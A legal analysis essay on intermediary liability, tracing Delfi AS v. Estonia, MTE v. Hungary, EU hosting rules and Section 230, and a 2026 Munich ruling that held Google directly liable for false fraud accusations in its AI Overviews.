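# Delfi AS v. Estonia as a precedent for liability for AI outputs

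## The Delfi judgment: what the portal did and why it was held liable

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015) concerns whether a news portal can be held liable for comments its readers post under an article. Delfi, an Estonian portal, had lost a defamation case in Estonia over abusive comments, although it deleted them on the day the victim complained. It then took Estonia to the European Court, which hears complaints that European states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights. The court's Grand Chamber held, by fifteen votes to two, that Estonia had not violated Delfi's freedom of expression. According to the court's announcement of the *Grand Chamber judgment* (2015), this was the first complaint it had received about liability for readers' comments on a news portal. A similar question now arises when a company's AI model generates a false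 statement about a real person, and a judge must decide whether the company is liable for words that none of its staff chose.

The writer and the publisher of a defamatory statement are both liable for it. A publisher is anyone the law holds liable for a statement as if it were their own, whether or not they wrote it, such as a newspaper that prints a reader's letter. An intermediary carries, stores or finds what other people say. A host, for example, is an intermediary that stores users' posts on its servers. But the Council of Europe observes in *Internet Intermediaries* that one company may perform several functions at once, some of which resemble a publisher's.

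Many legal systems give intermediaries a safe harbour, a rule that frees them from liability for other people's content, usually on conditions. A common condition is notice and take-down, which requires the host to remove unlawful content once someone reports it. Such a rule depends on actual knowledge, meaning that the host in fact knows of the unlawful content. A stricter rule requires only constructive knowledge, meaning that the host ought to have known of it. Much of the disagreement in Delfi is about whether a state may use the stricter rule.

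Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to pass on information. A state may restrict this freedom only under a law whose effects people can foresee, for a legitimate aim, and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, a restriction must be proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than its aim justifies. Article 8 protects private life, including reputation. The court gives the two rights equal respect, and where national judges have balanced them using its criteria, it needs strong reasons to replace their view with its own.

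Delfi brought the case against Estonia, so the Strasbourg judges had to decide whether Estonia had gone too far in making Delfi pay. They did not have to decide whether Estonia was obliged to do so, or whether any other country should. Their finding of no violation therefore allows a state to impose this kind of liability but does not require it to.

### The comments and the Estonian courts

In 2006 Delfi was one of the largest news sites in Estonia. Its articles received about 10,000 comments a day, most of them under pseudonyms. Comments went online automatically, and nobody at Delfi read them first. Software deleted any that contained the stems of certain obscene words. Readers could flag a comment as *leim*, an Estonian word for an insulting or hateful message on the internet, and Delfi would then take it down. Anyone defamed by a comment could also write to the company directly. Delfi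 banned threats, insults and incitement in its rules, and told users that they alone were liable for their comments.

In September 2005 the weekly *Eesti Ekspress* had already published an open letter to the minister of justice and other officials that named Delfi as a source of brutal mockery. The minister replied that the people insulted could sue Delfi for damages, and the European Court of Human Rights later counted this reply against the company.

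On 24 January 2006 Delfi published an article headed "SLK Destroyed Planned Ice Road". Ice roads are public roads that cross the frozen sea in winter between the Estonian mainland and some of the islands. SLK ran the ferries, and a man the judgment calls L. sat on its supervisory board and owned most or all of its shares. The article drew 185 comments in two days, about twenty of which abused or threatened L. One recommended lynching, as a warning to others. Another called him a "sick Jew" and told him to burn in his own ship. Some were much milder, such as "a good man lives a long time, a shitty man a day or two".

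L.'s lawyers wrote to Delfi on 9 March, asking it to remove twenty comments and pay 500,000 kroons, about €32,000. Delfi removed the comments the same day, some six weeks after they appeared, but refused to pay.

L. sued and at first lost. In 2007 the Harju County Court held that Delfi's role in running its comment section was mechanical and passive, so the safe harbour in Estonia's Information Society Services Act, which implemented the EU's Directive on electronic commerce, covered it. The Tallinn Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the case back. The County Court then applied the general law of obligations, treated Delfi as the publisher of the comments, gave the disclaimer no effect and awarded L. 5,000 kroons (€320), a hundredth of what he had asked for. The Court of Appeal upheld this at the end of 2008. It held that Delfi did not have to check comments in advance, but that having chosen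 not to, it needed some other system for removing unlawful ones quickly and could not in good faith leave victims to watch for them.

The Supreme Court confirmed the result in June 2009 and explained why the hosting exemption, which EU law retains in a newer statute, did not apply. The court read the exemption as protecting a service whose activity is merely technical, automatic and passive, so that the provider neither knows nor controls what it stores. Delfi did control the comments, even though it seldom used that control. It wrote the rules and deleted comments that broke them, while users could not change or delete their comments after posting them. Delfi also had an economic interest in the comments, since more comments brought more visits, and more visits brought more advertising revenue.

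The Supreme Court concluded from this that Delfi and the commenters were all publishers, and that L. could choose whom to sue. But it accepted that nobody can reasonably expect a portal to edit comments before publication as a newspaper edits its letters page. So Delfi was a publisher with lighter duties than a newspaper, but the court was not clear about how much lighter. It wrote that Delfi should have prevented the publication of clearly unlawful comments, and also that Delfi had unlawfully failed to remove them on its own initiative afterwards. The difference between these two duties became important in Strasbourg.

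### How the Grand Chamber reasoned

A seven-judge Chamber of the Strasbourg court unanimously found for Estonia in October 2013. Delfi asked for a rehearing, supported by 69 signatories including internet companies, media organisations, universities and human rights groups (Voorhoof, 2015). The Grand Chamber reached the same result on narrower grounds.

The Court said the case concerned a large, professionally managed news portal that published its own articles for profit and invited readers to comment on them. It did not concern discussion forums or bulletin boards where users raise any topic without steering from the manager, or social media platforms whose provider offers no content and whose users may be private people running a page as a hobby. The Court found that most of the comments were hate speech or direct calls for violence and were "clearly unlawful", meaning that anyone could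 see they were unlawful without linguistic or legal analysis.

Critics attacked both limits. The two dissenting judges called the exclusion of other forums "damage control" and remarked that "Freedom of expression cannot be a matter of a hobby". Voorhoof shares their doubts. Guillemin, writing in *Case Law, Strasbourg* for the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19, which had intervened in the case, objected to the judges' labelling of the comments. The Estonian courts had treated them as insults to L.'s honour, but the Grand Chamber relabelled them as hate speech without examining each one. Guillemin saw nothing manifestly unlawful in, for instance, a comment that merely asked whether anyone could defy "these shits". The objection is fair, because the judges wrote of "the majority" of the comments without ever saying which ones they meant, although much of the ruling depends on the label. In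 the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), the court's registry still explains the outcome by the extreme nature of the comments and contrasts it with MTE v. Hungary, where comments without hate speech or threats led to the opposite result.

Delfi also argued that it could not have foreseen its liability, because Estonian and EU law expressly protected hosts. The Grand Chamber did not decide whether the Estonian courts had read EU law correctly, because that is not its job. It considered only whether Delfi could have foreseen the result. It thought Delfi could have, because Delfi was a professional publisher with access to legal advice, and the minister of justice had said publicly, months before the article, that people could sue it. The dissenters were unconvinced. They wrote that "only divine legal counsel" could have been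 sure in 2006, since as late as 2013 a court in Cyprus had needed to ask the EU's Court of Justice about the liability of news portal publishers.

That left proportionality, which the judges examined under four heads.

The judges first considered the context of the comments. The article was balanced and contained nothing offensive, but the portal actively called for comments and earned money from them, which weighed against Delfi. Since only Delfi could alter or delete a comment once it was posted, the judges agreed that it had exercised "a substantial degree of control" and had gone beyond the role of a passive, purely technical service.

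L. might not have been able to sue the commenters instead, because they could not always be traced. Estonian courts sometimes ordered portals and internet providers to reveal who had posted a comment, but the computer used could be found only in some cases. Delfi had done nothing to make its commenters traceable. The judges added that a media company usually has more money than the person who defamed someone, and that making the company bear the risk that the victim gets no redress is not in itself disproportionate. Voorhoof would have preferred the state to make platforms help identify people who post manifest hate speech, since that does less damage to everyone else's comments.

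The judges accepted that Delfi had taken some measures and had not "wholly neglected" its duty to avoid harm. But its word filter had missed open hatred and blatant threats that involved no hidden meanings, and the comments had stayed up for six weeks. The article had apparently drawn well above the average number of comments, which the editors could easily have noticed.

The judges thought €320 was by no means disproportionate for one of the country's largest portals. The sum was compensation to L., although the court called it a fine in its own announcement. In later Estonian cases of the same kind, portals had taken comments down and paid nothing. Judge Zupančič, in a concurring opinion, thought that the award was clearly inadequate and that no mass medium should be allowed to publish anonymous comments.

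The most important sentence of the judgment is in paragraph 159. The judges first accepted that notice and take-down, with effective procedures for a quick response, can in many cases balance the interests of everyone involved. But they held that where readers' comments take the form of hate speech and direct threats to people's physical safety, a state may make an internet news portal liable, without breaching Article 10, if the portal does not take steps to delete clearly unlawful comments without delay. This applies "even without notice from the alleged victim or from third parties". The judges wrote that the rights of others "may entitle" states to impose liability, so states are permitted but not required to do so. Given the limits set out at the start of the judgment, the permission covers large commercial news portals that invite comments on their own articles. It does not extend to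 a defamatory comment that a reader could identify as false only by checking the facts. The judges had no such case before them and did not say that liability without notice would be unlawful there.

### A duty to remove and a duty to prevent

Before the Grand Chamber could call the liability proportionate, it had to settle what Delfi was liable for. The Estonian Supreme Court had faulted Delfi both for failing to prevent the comments and for leaving them up. On the first ground, a portal could be safe only by checking every comment before it appeared, while on the second, a quick deletion would have been enough. In paragraph 153 the Grand Chamber assumed the less strict reading, under which Delfi would have escaped liability if it had removed the comments without delay after publication. In paragraph 154 it set out to decide whether the Estonian courts had good enough reasons for holding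 Delfi liable on that basis.

Four judges in the majority, Raimondi, Karakaş, De Gaetano and Kjølbro, wrote separately that "the outcome of the case might have been different" had the court understood the Supreme Court to impose a duty to prevent unlawful comments from appearing, because such a duty would in practice force a portal to screen every comment in advance. They also wished the court had stated a general principle, and offered their own. In their view, a state may hold a portal like Delfi liable for clearly unlawful comments if the portal "knew, or ought to have known" that such comments would appear or had appeared, and also if it fails to act promptly once someone makes it aware of them. To decide what a portal ought to have known, a court may look at the nature of the comments, the subject of the article, the portal's history, the number of comments and how long they stayed online.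 The four judges had no doubts about the facts of this case, and wrote that not noticing such comments for six weeks "almost amounts to wilful ignorance".

This is an explicit constructive knowledge standard. A portal that ought to have known that unlawful comments *would* appear seems to have some duty before they do. The four judges accepted this when they added that a state may penalise a failure to take reasonable measures to prevent clearly unlawful comments or to remove them. Presumably they meant a working filter rather than a human check on every post, but they did not say so.

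On another point they went further than the majority, because they thought that Article 8 may in certain circumstances oblige a state to place duties on news portals to protect people's reputations. The majority said only that liability for unlawful speech must in principle remain available as a remedy, not that the remedy has to be against the portal. Paragraph 159 therefore permits states to hold portals liable but does not require them to.

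Guillemin thought the distinction between removing and preventing comments was a "legal fudge". A portal that must delete comments promptly without waiting for a complaint has to look at all of them, so in her view this duty has the same practical effect as a duty to monitor and prevent. She has a point about monitoring, but the two duties still differ somewhat for the commenter, whose words at least appear before anyone judges them, and for the portal, which has some time to act.

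### The dissent and the majority's answers

In their dissent, Judges Sajó and Tsotsoria made a series of arguments, each depending on the one before it. They first argued that the Court's majority had approved a standard of constructive knowledge, because a portal that must remove comments before anyone has complained is liable for comments it does not know about. By their account, the overwhelming majority of Council of Europe states applied a standard of actual knowledge and notice.

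Liability based on constructive knowledge leads companies to monitor, because they can reliably delete unreported comments only by checking every comment as it is posted, at all hours. The dissenters considered such liability to be, in practice, strict liability and no different from blanket prior restraint.

The dissenters argued that monitoring under threat of liability then leads to the removal of lawful speech. They relied on the American legal scholar Jack Balkin and his term "collateral censorship", which occurs when the state holds one private party, A, liable for what another private party, B, says, and A has the power to block B. Because A is liable for any unlawful comment it leaves up, while B bears the loss of a lawful comment deleted without a trial, A will delete whatever looks doubtful. The dissenters recalled that the authorities once arrested the printer of the *Drapier's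 Letters* while Jonathan Swift, their anonymous author, went on preaching undisturbed.

They wrote that companies wanting to avoid trouble will end up disabling comments, since that will be the real safe harbour.

They also denied that Delfi resembled a publisher in the relevant respect. A newspaper editor typically works with employed journalists and can read an article before deciding to print it. Delfi mostly did not know its commenters, and its staff did not decide whether a comment went online. "Control presupposes knowledge", they wrote, and being able to delete a comment later is not the same as having known about it. They also did not see why profit should count, since people have produced ideas for money for three hundred years without losing protection for them. They still accepted liability based on actual knowledge, and they could not rule out that the fight against racist speech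 might justify a duty of care beyond what Delfi had done. But they objected that nobody had worked out what that duty was, or examined whether the filter was adequate by the standards of 2006.

The majority gave its answers in paragraphs 157 to 161. It refused to equate a large portal's duty to limit hate speech with "private censorship", since people have ample opportunities to make themselves heard elsewhere on the internet. Those opportunities reduce what a commenter loses when a comment is deleted, but they don't answer Balkin's argument, which is about which comments a nervous company will delete. The majority's best reply to him is that its rule covers only clearly unlawful comments, which a portal should seldom have trouble recognizing. The strength of that reply depends on how clear the category is.

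The majority's argument about victims is stronger. Somebody has to find the threats, and a large portal can watch its own pages far more easily than a potential victim can watch the whole internet. Some hate speech attacks a group, so no particular person is there to complain. The dissenters replied in a footnote that L. and his company might have been expected to follow an article about their own business on a very important news site. That expectation may be reasonable for a ferry owner, but it is much less reasonable for a private person.

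The majority could point out that the predicted closing of comment sections had not happened at Delfi itself by 2015. Delfi remained by far the most popular Estonian site for posting comments, and most comments were still anonymous. According to the Estonian government, the monthly number of comments rose from 190,000 in 2009 to 300,000 in 2013, and the company employed five moderators. The figures are less informative about over-removal. In August 2009 Delfi's moderators deleted 15,000 comments, about 8 per cent of the total, while defamatory ones made up less than half a per cent. Most of the other deleted comments were spam or off topic, which a portal might well delete without fear of a lawsuit. By 2013 Delfi was deleting 20,000 to 30,000 comments a month, but the judgment contains no breakdown of those by type.

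Other Estonian newspapers did narrow access to their comment sections. Postimees, Delfi's main rival, restricted commenting to registered and identified users. *Õhtuleht*, a national daily, restricted it to subscribers, and its editor-in-chief did not rule out ending comments altogether, according to ERR News' *Daily Õhtuleht restricts online commenting to subscribers-only*. The reason he gave was abusive and threatening comments, not liability for them, though the restriction looks like what the dissenters predicted.

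## How the same comments fare under MTE v. Hungary, EU law and Section 230

Delfi lost largely because of what its readers had written. Less than eight months later, in MTE v. Hungary, the Strasbourg court had to decide whether websites could be held liable for comments that were merely rude.

### Rude comments about a company

*Magyar Tartalomszolgáltatók Egyesülete and Index.hu Zrt v. Hungary* (2016), usually called MTE v. Hungary, is a European Court of Human Rights case brought by MTE, the self-regulatory association of Hungarian internet content providers, and Index, one of the country's major news portals. In February 2010 MTE published an opinion criticising two property websites, owned by the same company, that ran advertisements free for thirty days and then began charging without telling the advertisers first. Index republished the opinion in its consumer protection column. A reader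 on MTE's site called the owner a "sly, rubbish, mug company". A reader on Index told the people behind the sites to "go and shit a hedgehog" and wished them dead.

The company sued twelve days after the opinion appeared, without first requesting any removal. MTE and Index deleted the comments as soon as they learned of the lawsuit, but the Hungarian courts still held them liable. The first court compared the comments to readers' letters. The Budapest Court of Appeal rejected that comparison because nobody had edited the comments. It relied on objective liability, which does not depend on fault. On this view, MTE and Index became liable for any unlawful comment by letting readers comment at all, and deleting it could affect only the compensation. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, agreed and refused to treat MTE and Index as hosts. The courts awarded no damages, but each applicant had to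 pay 116,000 forints in fees and costs.

A seven-judge Chamber in Strasbourg unanimously found that Hungary had violated Article 10. The judges included Sajó and Tsotsoria, who had dissented in Delfi, and Zupančič, who had thought the €320 awarded against Delfi was too little. The Chamber distinguished Delfi mainly because these comments, though offensive and vulgar, were not clearly unlawful and certainly did not amount to hate speech or incitement to violence. It also noted that MTE was a non-profit association with no known economic interest in the comments, but that reason did not apply to Index, which also won.

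The judges then applied the factors from Delfi, which they considered relevant even in a case "free of the pivotal element of hate speech". The article was on a matter of public interest, and the comments were opinions, some from customers who felt tricked, in a style common on the internet. The Hungarian courts had not asked whether the company could have sued the commenters. Both sites had disclaimers, rules against unlawful comments and a notice-and-take-down system, and Index also had moderators who checked some comments after publication. The company's reputation was a commercial interest without the moral weight of a person's dignity, and the authorities were already looking into its conduct. The judges thought that saying a site which allows unfiltered comments should expect some of them to break the law demanded "excessive and impracticable forethought".

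These factors alone make it hard to explain why Delfi lost and Index won. Both were large commercial portals that let readers comment under pseudonyms without prior review, and both deleted the comments as soon as they heard from the victim. The judges also gave similar facts different weight. In Delfi, the difficulty of tracing commenters was a reason to hold the portal liable, while in MTE the judges criticised the Hungarian courts for never looking into it. The small award against Delfi helped show that its burden was proportionate. MTE involved no award, but the judges did not consider this decisive, because liability itself might push a portal to close its comment section.

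The distinction between the cases therefore has to rest mostly on the content of the comments, which Judge Kūris called the "decisive difference" in a concurring opinion. That difference is substantial, because a moderator can tell at once that a call to lynch someone must be removed, but would have to know something about a company and the local law of insult to judge a comment calling the company rubbish. The rules on liability also differed. Under the Hungarian rule, a site could protect itself only by screening every comment or closing the section, which the Hungarian government told the court the applicants could have done. As the Grand Chamber understood the Estonian rule, Delfi could have avoided liability by deleting the comments quickly.

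MTE does not decide whether a portal is liable without notice for a defamatory statement of fact, which falls between the two cases. The judges stressed that they were dealing with value judgments, and the victim was a company that had never asked for removal. A false claim that a named private person committed fraud can do far more harm than the hedgehog comment, but a portal is even less able to recognise it as unlawful, because nothing on the screen shows that it is false. The remark about impracticable forethought suggests that liability without notice would fail here too.

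### Strasbourg after MTE

Two later cases partly fill the gap. In both, the victims complained under Article 8 that their national courts had not held a website liable. In Pihl v. Sweden (2017), an anonymous reader of a small non-profit association's blog called a man a "hash-junkie", which is an accusation of fact. The association deleted the comment the day after he complained. In Høiness v. Norway (2019), readers of a business news site's forum made crude sexual remarks about a well-known lawyer, and the site removed them promptly once notified. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against both complainants and noted that the comments were neither hate speech nor incitement to violence. A state may therefore limit such victims to notice and take-down, at least where the site acts fast. This is consistent with Delfi, which permits states to impose stricter liability but doesn't require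 it.

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights moved back towards liability in *Sanchez v. France* (2023). French courts had fined an election candidate, Julien Sanchez, for not deleting other people's anti-Muslim comments from his public Facebook wall. The Grand Chamber found no violation, by thirteen votes to four. The judges thought liability should be shared among everyone involved, and that some minimum of moderation or filtering by the host or the account holder was desirable even without a complaint. In Delfi, the court had expressly set aside social media pages that people run as a hobby. A politician's campaign page is not a hobby, but Sanchez was not a company with paid moderators either. However, the comments were again hate speech, and the court noted that the French courts had specifically examined whether he knew of them.

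In *Alexandru Pătraşcu c. Roumanie* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an opera enthusiast after Romanian courts made him pay for comments on his Facebook page about a scandal at the Bucharest opera. It held that Romanian law did not define clearly enough what a person risks by opening a page to comments, so the liability had no adequate legal basis. The court therefore did not need to decide how much an ordinary user must moderate comments. The free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 welcomed the result in *European Court of Human Rights Facebook user shielded from liability*, but regretted that the court had not reconciled it with the earlier cases.

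### The European Union's exemption for hosts

The European Union has its own court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and its own safe harbour for hosts. Article 14 of the Directive on electronic commerce exempts a host from liability if it has no actual knowledge of illegal content and, where someone claims damages, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that gains such knowledge keeps the exemption if it acts expeditiously to remove the content. Article 15 forbids member states to impose a general obligation to monitor what users store. Both rules are now in the Digital Services Act. The law firm De Bandt explains that the hosting exemption is now Article 6, and heise online's *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ* places the ban on general monitoring in Article 8.

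The reference to apparent illegality also covers constructive knowledge. In L'Oréal v eBay (2011) the Court of Justice asked whether a diligent business, knowing what the host knew, should have recognised the illegality. But the host does not have to search for such facts. If Delfi had counted as a host, it would probably have owed L. nothing, since it deleted the comments on the day his lawyers wrote. Much therefore depended on the Estonian Supreme Court's view that Delfi was too active to count as a host.

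Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, a complaint gives a host knowledge only if a diligent host could identify the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint about a death threat easily meets this test. A bare assertion that an accusation of fraud is false often will not, though a court judgment or a document that disproves the accusation might. A host that loses the exemption is liable only if national law provides a ground for liability.

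The Court of Justice narrowed the exemption on 16 June 2026. Coyote System, a French company whose navigation service passes on drivers' alerts about roadside checks, was challenging a decree that let the authorities block some of those alerts. A French court asked whether such a service is a host. According to the summary in ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), the judges held that knowledge and control are independent grounds for losing the exemption. A company can therefore control content it is unaware of, if its algorithm goes beyond categorising and indexing and determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" the content appears. Such a company is also no longer protected by the ban on general monitoring. A subheading in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026) more bluntly describes providers as liable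 for the content they control.

This wording could cover most social media feeds. The digital rights organisation EFF objects that every host has some control over users' posts, and that the test should be control over what a post says, not how it is displayed. It notes that in YouTube and Cyando (2021) the same court treated a platform that ranks and recommends videos as generally able to rely on the exemption, and that EU legislators rejected proposals to withdraw the exemption from platforms that promote content. EFF nevertheless thinks the Digital Services Act would probably not have changed the outcome, and suspects that the nature of Coyote's service influenced the judges. Linklaters' *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* also sees no obvious reason to expect a different result, because recital 18 of the Act denies the exemption to a provider with "knowledge of, or control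 over" the information. The recital's wording supports the judges, although EFF better explains what the legislators were trying to do.

A month later the court repeated its test in AGCOM v Google Ireland, a case about gambling videos on YouTube (text in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH*, 2026). Google lost the exemption for channels with which it shared advertising revenue, because it had examined their main content before accepting them as partners. But the court added that neither a third party's complaint nor the use of tools that detect illegal content by itself makes a host an active provider.

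These rulings might not have hurt Delfi. It would probably keep the exemption today despite its word filter, and listing comments by time hardly sets an order of priority in the portal's own interest. A portal whose software moves the most provocative comments to the top is much more likely to lose the exemption. The Estonian Supreme Court relied on other factors, such as Delfi's rules and its power to delete comments, which nearly every comment section has.

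Data protection law gives a victim another way around the exemption. In August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The first court awarded her €7,000, but a second ruled for Russmedia because it was only a host, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data protection* (2025). A third court then asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

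In *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Russmedia was a controller under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), meaning that it helped determine why and how the woman's data were processed. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms allowed it to copy, modify and pass them on. Before publication, such an operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe. If not, it must refuse to publish the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. Data about someone's sex life remain sensitive even if they are false. An operator that breaches these duties cannot rely on the hosting exemption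 as a defence.

This ruling is stricter than Delfi. The duty begins before publication, so even removal within an hour comes too late, and EU law itself imposes it, whereas Delfi only left states free to impose liability. The judges denied that the duty amounts to general monitoring, but a marketplace can hardly find the sensitive advertisements without checking all of them. Guillemin made the same objection to the duty in Delfi. The ruling concerns marketplaces, and the GDPR also allows exceptions for journalism, so the ruling may never apply to a newspaper's comment section. If it did, the comment that called L. a "sick Jew" would be an obvious candidate for the duty to check, since it purports to reveal his ethnic origin or religion. The duty would not cover an accusation of fraud, which is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data.

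### Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act

In the United States, Section 230 would have defeated L.'s claim against Delfi at the outset. Congress passed it in 1996, reversing the rule from a New York court's 1995 decision about the online service Prodigy. An anonymous Prodigy user had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud in October 1994, and the court treated Prodigy as the publisher because it moderated its bulletin boards. The Estonian Supreme Court later reasoned in much the same way about Delfi. Under the New York rule, a service could reduce its risk by not moderating at all.

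Under Section 230(c)(1), no provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A website can therefore be protected for its readers' comments but not for its own articles, for which it is the content provider. Because responsibility "in part" is enough, two parties can be content providers for the same text, which matters when a company's AI model writes it.

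The first appeals court to interpret the provision read it very broadly. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), someone had posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received a flood of abuse and death threats. He told AOL, but new posts kept appearing. He argued that AOL should at least be liable as a distributor, like a bookseller who keeps selling a book after learning that it is defamatory. The court held that distributor liability is a kind of publisher liability, so Section 230 rules it out too. It reasoned that if services were liable once notified, they would have to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about it. Deleting the post would always be safer, so anyone who disliked a post could get it removed by complaining.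 Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that Zeran and later decisions had read more immunity into the statute than its text supports, since Congress mentioned publishers and speakers but not distributors.

A site loses the immunity when it helps to create what is unlawful about the content. Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose preferences from its menus. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), a federal appeals court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory answers, because it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The site remained immune for whatever users typed into an open box for additional comments. Roommates.com eventually won on other grounds, but the material contribution test remained in place.

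Jones v. Dirty World (2014) shows how much a site can do without meeting this test. The gossip site TheDirty.com invited readers to send in "dirt", and its manager chose what to post and added remarks. It published false sexual claims about Sarah Jones, a teacher and cheerleader, and refused to remove them when she asked. A jury awarded her $338,000. The appeals court reversed, holding that a site does not become responsible for the defamatory content of posts by selecting them, keeping them up or encouraging readers to submit more. Delfi did much less, and its invitation to comment and power to delete would not have made it responsible for its readers' comments.

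The case for immunity is the one the Delfi dissenters made about collateral censorship. Immunity removes a site's reason to delete whatever looks doubtful, and lets it moderate without fear of being treated as a publisher for doing so. It also lets a small forum end a lawsuit early and avoid a full trial, which could ruin it even if it won.

The argument against immunity is that it leaves people like Zeran and Jones with a claim only against the writer, who may be anonymous or have no money. It also protects a site that solicits abuse as fully as one that tries to prevent it. In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes proposed keeping the immunity only for services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses, a standard similar to that of the four concurring judges in Delfi. Their proposal would end immunity for TheDirty.com, but small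 sites would also lose much of the protection of early dismissal, because a court would first have to decide what was reasonable.

American law does use notice and take-down elsewhere. Copyright holders have had it since 1998, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Courts have also begun to question immunity for ranking content. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not bar claims over the death of a ten-year-old girl to whom it had recommended a "blackout challenge" video. This is close to the Court of Justice's reasoning about algorithms, although most earlier American decisions had gone the other way.

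### A death threat and a false accusation of fraud

Suppose an anonymous reader posts two comments under an article on a large commercial news portal. One threatens to kill a named private person, and the other falsely accuses that person of fraud. The portal neither wrote nor ranked the comments. Delfi and MTE determine only what a state may do, so the portal cannot learn from the first two rows whether its own country makes it liable.

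| | Death threat, before notice | Death threat, after notice | False accusation of fraud, before notice | False accusation of fraud, after notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delfi** | State may impose liability if the portal does not delete it without delay | Same | Not decided | Not decided, but notice and take-down is often an appropriate balance |
| **MTE** | Same as Delfi | Same as Delfi | Not decided for false facts; liability for mere insults violated Article 10 | Not decided, but liability for ignoring a notice is probably allowed |
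| **Digital Services Act** | Exempt unless the portal already knows of it | Exempt only if the portal removes it expeditiously | Exempt unless the portal knows facts that make the illegality apparent | Exempt unless the notice makes the illegality clear and the portal fails to act |
| **Section 230** | Immune from civil claims as publisher | Same | Immune | Immune, even if the portal refuses to remove it |

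## What courts have decided about false statements made by AI

In the cases discussed so far, someone other than the defendant had written the offending words. An AI model, however, generates new text, images or sound in response to each request, often out of other people's material. When this AI output is false, a court may first have to decide whose statement it is. German courts have begun to answer that question, while the main American rulings have rested on other grounds.

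### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Google's AI Overviews are short texts that an AI model writes in answer to a search. They appear with the ordinary search results and include links to web pages. On 20 January 2026 someone searched for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with *Betrugsmasche*, the German for "scam", a word that Google's autocomplete suggests after the shop's name. The Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It connected the publisher and a subsidiary, which uses the name GeraMond, with companies they had nothing to do with. It also accused them of luring customers into subscription traps and changing names to avoid being traced, and advised readers on how to respond. A search six days later produced another accusation, that the publisher billed customers for services such as business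 listings on the basis of phone calls that never took place. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning mentioned neither publisher.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, but Google gave no binding promise that the old text would not reappear. The publishers asked the Munich Regional Court for an interim injunction.

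German law lets the victim of a false statement demand that it stop, even if nobody was careless. Those who cause the harm by their own conduct are directly liable, and the law treats them more strictly than those who merely contribute to what someone else has done. A search engine normally belongs to the second group and has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule also covered its Overviews, but in its judgment of 28 May the court disagreed and held Google directly liable (LG München I, 2026).

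The court pointed first to the form of the text. The Overview answered the search with a "Yes", summarised the accusations in its own words, arranged them under headings that appeared on none of the linked pages, and recommended what to do. It did not list pages or show extracts from them. The court also reasoned that Google had to accept the results as its own because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only one able to influence the algorithms behind it.

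The court gave more weight to the content. None of the linked pages contained claims that the publishers were connected with the other companies or frequently switched between names. If Google had shown only search results, the law firm's article would have been very unlikely to appear as the first source for these claims.

Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court had held that nobody can reasonably expect a search engine to check whether pages are lawful before listing them. It reasoned that people could not find their way around the internet without search engines, and that a search engine cannot investigate what pages say because it has no contact with the people who wrote them. The Munich judges thought that neither reason applied to Overviews, because Google can compare an Overview with the pages it draws on without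 contacting anyone, and a list of links is enough for people to use the internet.

The other decision, from 2013, concerned autocomplete and is harder to distinguish. The Federal Court of Justice had already treated the suggested search terms as Google's own content, but held Google liable only once Google knew of a possible violation. The Munich court replied that an Overview goes well beyond autocomplete because it answers a question, whereas autocomplete only suggests one. This fairly describes the difference in harm, since a reader learns much more from "Yes, it is known for dubious practices" than from the word "scam" in a search box. But it does not explain why Google would be better able to prevent the false answer before anyone complains. To explain this, the court had to rely on its earlier point that Google could check each Overview against its sources.

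Google also argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that users know they must not trust AI blindly. The court answered that a false statement does not become lawful because readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, which many people read without reading the article. The Overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that Overviews would lose much of their claimed usefulness if users had to check every link.

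Finally, the court considered what recourse victims would have. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to stop a false statement that took some effort to disprove.

This argument is strong for accusations that the model invented. It is weaker where the Overview may have drawn on customer reviews, because a publisher could at least try to sue a reviewer. Google submitted reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and unjustified reminders, and argued that parts of the Overview rested on them. The court held Google liable for those parts as well, because the reviews did not contain the statements in that form and Google had not shown that the statements were true. The judgment therefore also covers cases in which a model turns scattered complaints into a general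 statement of fact.

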